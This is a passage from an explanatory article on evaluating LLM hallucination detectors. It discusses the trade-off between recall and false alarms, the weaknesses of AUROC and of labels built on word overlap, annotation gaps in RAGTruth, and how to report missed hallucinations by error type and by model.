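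The same thing happens with real detectors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested several on the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*. Their figures imply that about 18% of the test answers contained hallucinations.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, with a small GPT-4 model | 93.8% | 20.9% | 35.8% |
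| LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 85.6% | 48.2% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on labelled answers | 70.0% | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Accepting every answer | 0% | – | about 82% |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. The fine-tuned model has the highest accuracy but misses 30% of the hallucinations, twice as many as the judge. The judge is slightly less accurate than a detector that accepts every answer would be. SelfCheckGPT has the best recall only because it also flags most of the sound answers.

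### Equal AUROC, unequal misses

AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) chose it partly for that reason in *PARALLAX*, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering 16 detection methods, also uses it as the main measure. But AUROC averages recall over every false-alarm rate, including rates few operators would accept, such as flagging half of all sound answers.

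AUROC is an average, so detectors with different weaknesses can have the same score. Suppose detector X scores half of the hallucinations as riskier than every sound answer but can't distinguish the other half from sound answers. Detector Y scores half of the sound answers as safer than every hallucination but can't distinguish the other half from hallucinations. Both have an AUROC of 0.75.

| | Detector X | Detector Y |
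|---|---|---|
| Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate | 50.5% | 2% |
| False-alarm rate at 95% recall | 90% | 47.5% |

X would suit the shopping assistant and Y would suit the hospital, though the hospital would have to review almost half of its sound answers. Some studies already report one of these rows: *D²HScore* (2025) gives the false-alarm rate at 95% recall alongside AUROC.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured recall at low false-alarm rates for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model that reasons before giving its verdict. On answers from *RAGTruth*, the model was 85.7% accurate at the default threshold. It caught 75.6% of the hallucinations but also flagged 12.2% of the sound answers. Recall fell to 32.5% when the threshold was set for 5% false alarms, and to 6.9% when it was set for 1%. The drop was much smaller on questions about Covid-19, where the model still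 caught 93.6% of the hallucinations at a 3% false-alarm rate.

Reasoning seems to be part of the cause. As the model reasoned, its probabilities rose towards certainty, even for sound answers that it wrongly flagged. Those answers end up near the top of the risk ranking, so a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging them also misses most hallucinations. Asking for a verdict without reasoning generally lowered accuracy but improved recall at the strictest thresholds, and combining the scores from both modes kept most of each advantage.

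### Catching the answer but missing the claim

Most benchmarks count a hallucinated answer as caught if the detector flags it for any reason. Suppose an answer gives the wrong dose and mixes up two doctors. A detector that flags only the mix-up gets full credit, but removing the flagged words would still leave the wrong dose in the answer.

Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to flag hallucinated answers in *RAGTruth* and mark the hallucinated text. It flagged 97.9% of the hallucinated answers but marked only 60.9% of the hallucinated text, by character count. A Llama-2-13B model that they fine-tuned for the task flagged 80.7% of those answers and marked 50.2% of that text.

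GPT-4-turbo's recall on whole answers was also high because it flagged so much. Only 18.4% of the text it marked was hallucinated, so it may have flagged some hallucinated answers because of sentences that contained no hallucination. On descriptions of restaurants and bars, it caught every hallucinated answer with a precision of 64.3%. Since 68.6% of these descriptions in the full collection contain hallucinations, it was probably flagging nearly every description, hallucinated or not.

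### Labels made by counting shared words

To measure recall, a benchmark must first label which answers are false. Many studies of question answering do this automatically with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, and the answer and the reference have m and n words, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

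Answers that score below a threshold, often 0.3, count as hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of answers this mislabels. The question "When was Pride and Prejudice written?" has the reference answer "1813". A model that replies with a twelve-word sentence ending in "1813" scores 2 × 1 / (12 + 1) ≈ 0.15, so its correct answer counts as a hallucination. When the reference is "24 episodes", the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5 and passes as correct.

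These labels have the same fault as the overlap detectors. With answer A as the reference, answer B shares seven words with it in the same order and scores 2 × 7 / (12 + 9) ≈ 0.67, so the benchmark would label the wrong dose as correct. An overlap detector that missed the error would be scored as right, and a better detector that flagged it would be scored as raising a false alarm.

To see how much such labels distort results, the study compared them with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 3,600 to 4,150 questions from each of NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, without being given any passages. The table gives AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open.

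| Detector | Word-overlap labels | LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank (spread of internal states) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (consistency of internal states across samples) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Under the overlap labels, flagging long answers beats every real detector. Mistral tended to give long answers, and 92% of its answers counted as hallucinations under the overlap labels, compared with 61% under the judge's labels. A detector could therefore score well by responding to length. In a separate test, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers added no new claims but raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

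The study's headline figure, a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score, comes from dividing the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score of 0.852, the drop is 31%. The effect was also much weaker for Llama, where some scores rose. For example, semantic entropy's average score across the three datasets went from 0.751 to 0.760.

Answer length remained a competitive signal even with the judge's labels. When the prompt included examples of short answers, the average length of several sampled answers reached a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy at 0.732 and above all the other detectors. For Llama, it reached 0.721, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.784 for perplexity. If a new detector can't beat answer length, its score is little evidence that it can recognize false answers.

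### How far to trust the judge's labels

Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. Compared with their verdicts, both labelling methods found 95.7% of the wrong answers. But people agreed with only 40.1% of the "hallucination" labels based on word overlap, compared with 73.6% of those from the judge. The team deliberately chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller in a random sample. (They can't have disagreed on every answer, or their recalls could not both be so high.)

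The judge's labels are better, but even here people rejected about a quarter of its hallucination labels. The judge also counted refusals to answer as hallucinations, which treats uncertainty as error.

Labels from an LLM create a further problem when the detector is also an LLM. If both miss the same false answer, the benchmark counts the detector's decision as correct. Chen and colleagues tested an LLM judge, prompted with three examples, on their benchmark, TRIVIA+. The judge's F1 score was 0.692 with human labels and 0.929 with LLM labels.

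### Metrics that disagree with people and one another

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of hallucination metric, from word overlap to a GPT-4 judge, on 37 language models and four datasets of dialogue and question answering. Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, have labels for individual responses, so the metrics can be compared with human judgement.

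The GPT-4 judge matched those labels best, with an average weighted F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. Other metrics were inconsistent across datasets. Critic, an entailment classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.83 on one part of Begin but 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues. An embedding-based metric scored 0.83 on HaluEval's questions but 0.43 on the same part of Begin, using a different measure for which guessing gives about 0.50.

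Correlations between the metrics were mostly weak, so a system that looks faithful by one metric may look unfaithful by another. Agreement between metrics could also be misleading. On two parts of Begin, a consistency metric and the embedding-based metric gave the correct label to more than 80% of the same responses, but both had labelled every response a hallucination. Most responses there were hallucinations, so the two metrics looked accurate and even overlapped heavily with better ones, which Kulkarni and colleagues call a "mirage" of success.

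### What *RAGTruth* labels, and what it leaves out

*RAGTruth* is less prone to these problems because people marked the hallucinated text by hand. Niu and colleagues sorted the marked passages into four types. The examples here, except for the reason in answer D, are invented additions to the Halden case.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Directly contradicts the passage, often with a wrong name or number | The limit is 4 g |
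| Subtle conflict | Changes the meaning, for instance with a stronger or weaker term | Halden advises adults to stay below 3 g |
| Evident baseless information | Invents a detail that the passage does not support | Dr Holm announced the change |
| Subtle baseless information | Adds an inference, opinion or common assumption | The limit is lower because high doses can damage the liver |

An "evident" hallucination is one that a person can easily verify as an error, but it can still be hard for an overlap or embedding check to detect. Niu and colleagues found that detectors caught evident hallucinations more often than subtle ones, but they show recall by type only in a graph, without exact figures. Many later studies don't separate the types. Shen, for example, labels an answer hallucinated if it contains marked text of any type, and acknowledges that this discards information about type and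 severity.

An overall score on *RAGTruth* also depends heavily on which models and tasks produced the hallucinations. All six answering models date from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2. The two OpenAI models produced 807 of the 7,664 hallucinated answers. A detector could miss all 807 and still have a recall of 89%.

Descriptions of businesses written from structured data make up 56% of the hallucinated answers. A program that flagged every business description and nothing else would reach an AUROC of 0.68 without reading any of them. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that features of the dataset may correlate with its labels in this way, and recommends reporting each task separately.

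Human labels can also be incomplete. Two annotators read each answer in *RAGTruth* and agreed on 91.8% of whole answers, but both can overlook the same error. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later re-annotation of 408 answers raised the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865. If a detector misses an error that the annotators also missed, the benchmark scores the detector as correct.

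Yu and colleagues then relabelled the whole test split. A language model flagged 1,546 answers as mislabelled, and two of the authors reviewed them. The relabelled split has 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original. The table gives recall on both relabelled sets for Yu and colleagues' detector and two others.

| Detector | Recall on the 408 answers | Recall on the full test split |
|---|---|---|
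| RT4CHART | 71.8% | 92.0% |
| Vectara's commercial checker | 26.9% | 60.8% |
| LettuceDetect | 23.3% | 54.5% |

Vectara's checker raised no false alarms on the 408 answers but missed nearly three-quarters of the hallucinated ones. RT4CHART's lead on the full split may be somewhat inflated, because its developers helped make the labels and both the detector and the labelling process used language models. But it also leads on the 408 answers, which other people relabelled.

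### False answers written to order

Scores also depend on how a benchmark's false answers were produced. Swapped answers and answers deliberately written to be false, such as HaluEval's, can be much easier to catch than ordinary errors. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same Mistral-7B model separately for each benchmark. Its F1 score was 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, whose errors arose naturally.

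TRIVIA+ may still contain too few errors like answer B. To find likely hallucinations with little effort, the team kept only questions on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference. An answer that differed from the reference by a single digit would usually score far higher, so the filter would remove that question. Detectors did about equally well on answers with different amounts of overlap, but that comparison can't include the removed questions.

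Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that much of the field's progress comes from such artefacts. A simple word-similarity score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the score compares an answer with the reference answer, which a detector in use doesn't have. All 22 methods they tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which conflicts with the AUROCs of almost 0.9 that other internal-state classifiers reached there. The difference may be due to their small sample of 500 RAGTruth answers, with 400 for training and 100 for testing.

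### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a detector only on correct text generally can't work, at least in an idealized setting. Such training would have avoided the expense of labelling errors.

Let K be the set of true statements and G the set of statements a language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector has a list of possible versions of K, but no label showing which one is real. It receives the true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and can check whether a given statement is in G. After each step, it outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

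For example, suppose the statements are whole numbers and the true ones are either the numbers from 1 up to some limit or all whole numbers. The model can produce every number. After seeing 1 to 5, the detector can't tell whether 5 is the limit, in which case the model hallucinates, or whether more numbers will follow.

An opponent can repeat 1 to 5 until the detector reports hallucinations, which it must eventually do because 5 might be the limit. The opponent then shows 6, 7, 8 and so on until the detector withdraws its report, which it must do because there might be no limit. The opponent can keep the detector switching its answer forever by repeating this process.

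Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection in this setting is possible exactly when a learner could identify K from true examples alone, which earlier work had shown to be impossible for most collections. (Their own illustration, in which the true statements are the multiples of some unknown number, is in fact solvable, because the smallest number shown eventually reveals the answer. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

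Labelled false statements remove the obstacle. If the detector is eventually given every possible statement marked true or false, it only has to check whether the model can produce any of the false ones. If the model hallucinates, the detector will eventually find one that it can.

The theorems concern detectors that judge a whole model rather than check answers against a passage. Every current model sometimes states something false, so the right verdict is already known. The setting has no questions or passages and assumes that every label is correct. The word "eventually" also sets no limit on how many examples the detector needs.

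Karbasi and colleagues argue that detection should be even harder in practice, because they left out noise and limits on computing power. But they also left out the retrieved passage, which can make detection easier. Their result supports training detectors on labelled errors, but it doesn't predict what share of hallucinations any detector will miss.

### A report that makes misses visible

A useful report gives recall at a stated false-alarm rate, separately for each type of error and each answering model. The next table is an invented example showing how many hallucinations a detector caught when set to flag 5% of sound answers.

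| Type of error | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name or number | 57 of 60 (95%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Wrong relation | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Unsupported addition | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| All errors | 83 of 100 (83%) | 19 of 40 (48%) |

The overall recall is 102 of 140, or 73%. A hospital that used the newer model and relied on that figure would expect to miss about a quarter of the model's hallucinations but would miss about half. Most of the newer model's wrong-relation errors would reach hospital staff.

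*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) shows why it is useful to report misses by type of error. Its detector missed 1.1% of overt hallucinations but 46.6% of errors involving the size of a figure, such as an ungrounded "3.3 billion". The study also reports that 32 of the 34 missed errors of size came from one set of experimental conditions, so the 46.6% rate may not apply elsewhere.

Evaluations should report counts as well as percentages. A detector that catches 18 of 20 hallucinations has a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. Evaluations should also report passage length, because scores can fall as passages get longer. On TRIVIA+, the LLM judge's F1 score was 0.712 for passages under 1,000 characters and 0.621 for those over 5,000, while the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.725 to 0.504.

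Once a detector is in use, nobody knows which of the accepted answers are false, so someone has to check a sample of them. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 of 300 claims that a verifier had accepted. The sample included all 11 claims that a separate judge had disputed and a random 89 of the other 289. The disputed claims were more likely to be wrong, so the study weights the two groups by their true shares:

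error rate among accepted claims = (289/300) × error rate in the random group + (11/300) × error rate in the disputed group.

If the experts found 1 error among the 89 and 6 among the 11, dividing 7 by 100 would give 7%, but the weighted estimate would be 3.1%. In the actual study, skipping the weights would have overstated the rate about threefold. To calculate recall from such an estimate, an operator also needs the number of real errors among the flagged claims. If the verifier had correctly flagged 20 errors and about 9 remained among the 300 accepted claims, its recall would be 20 of 29, or 69%.
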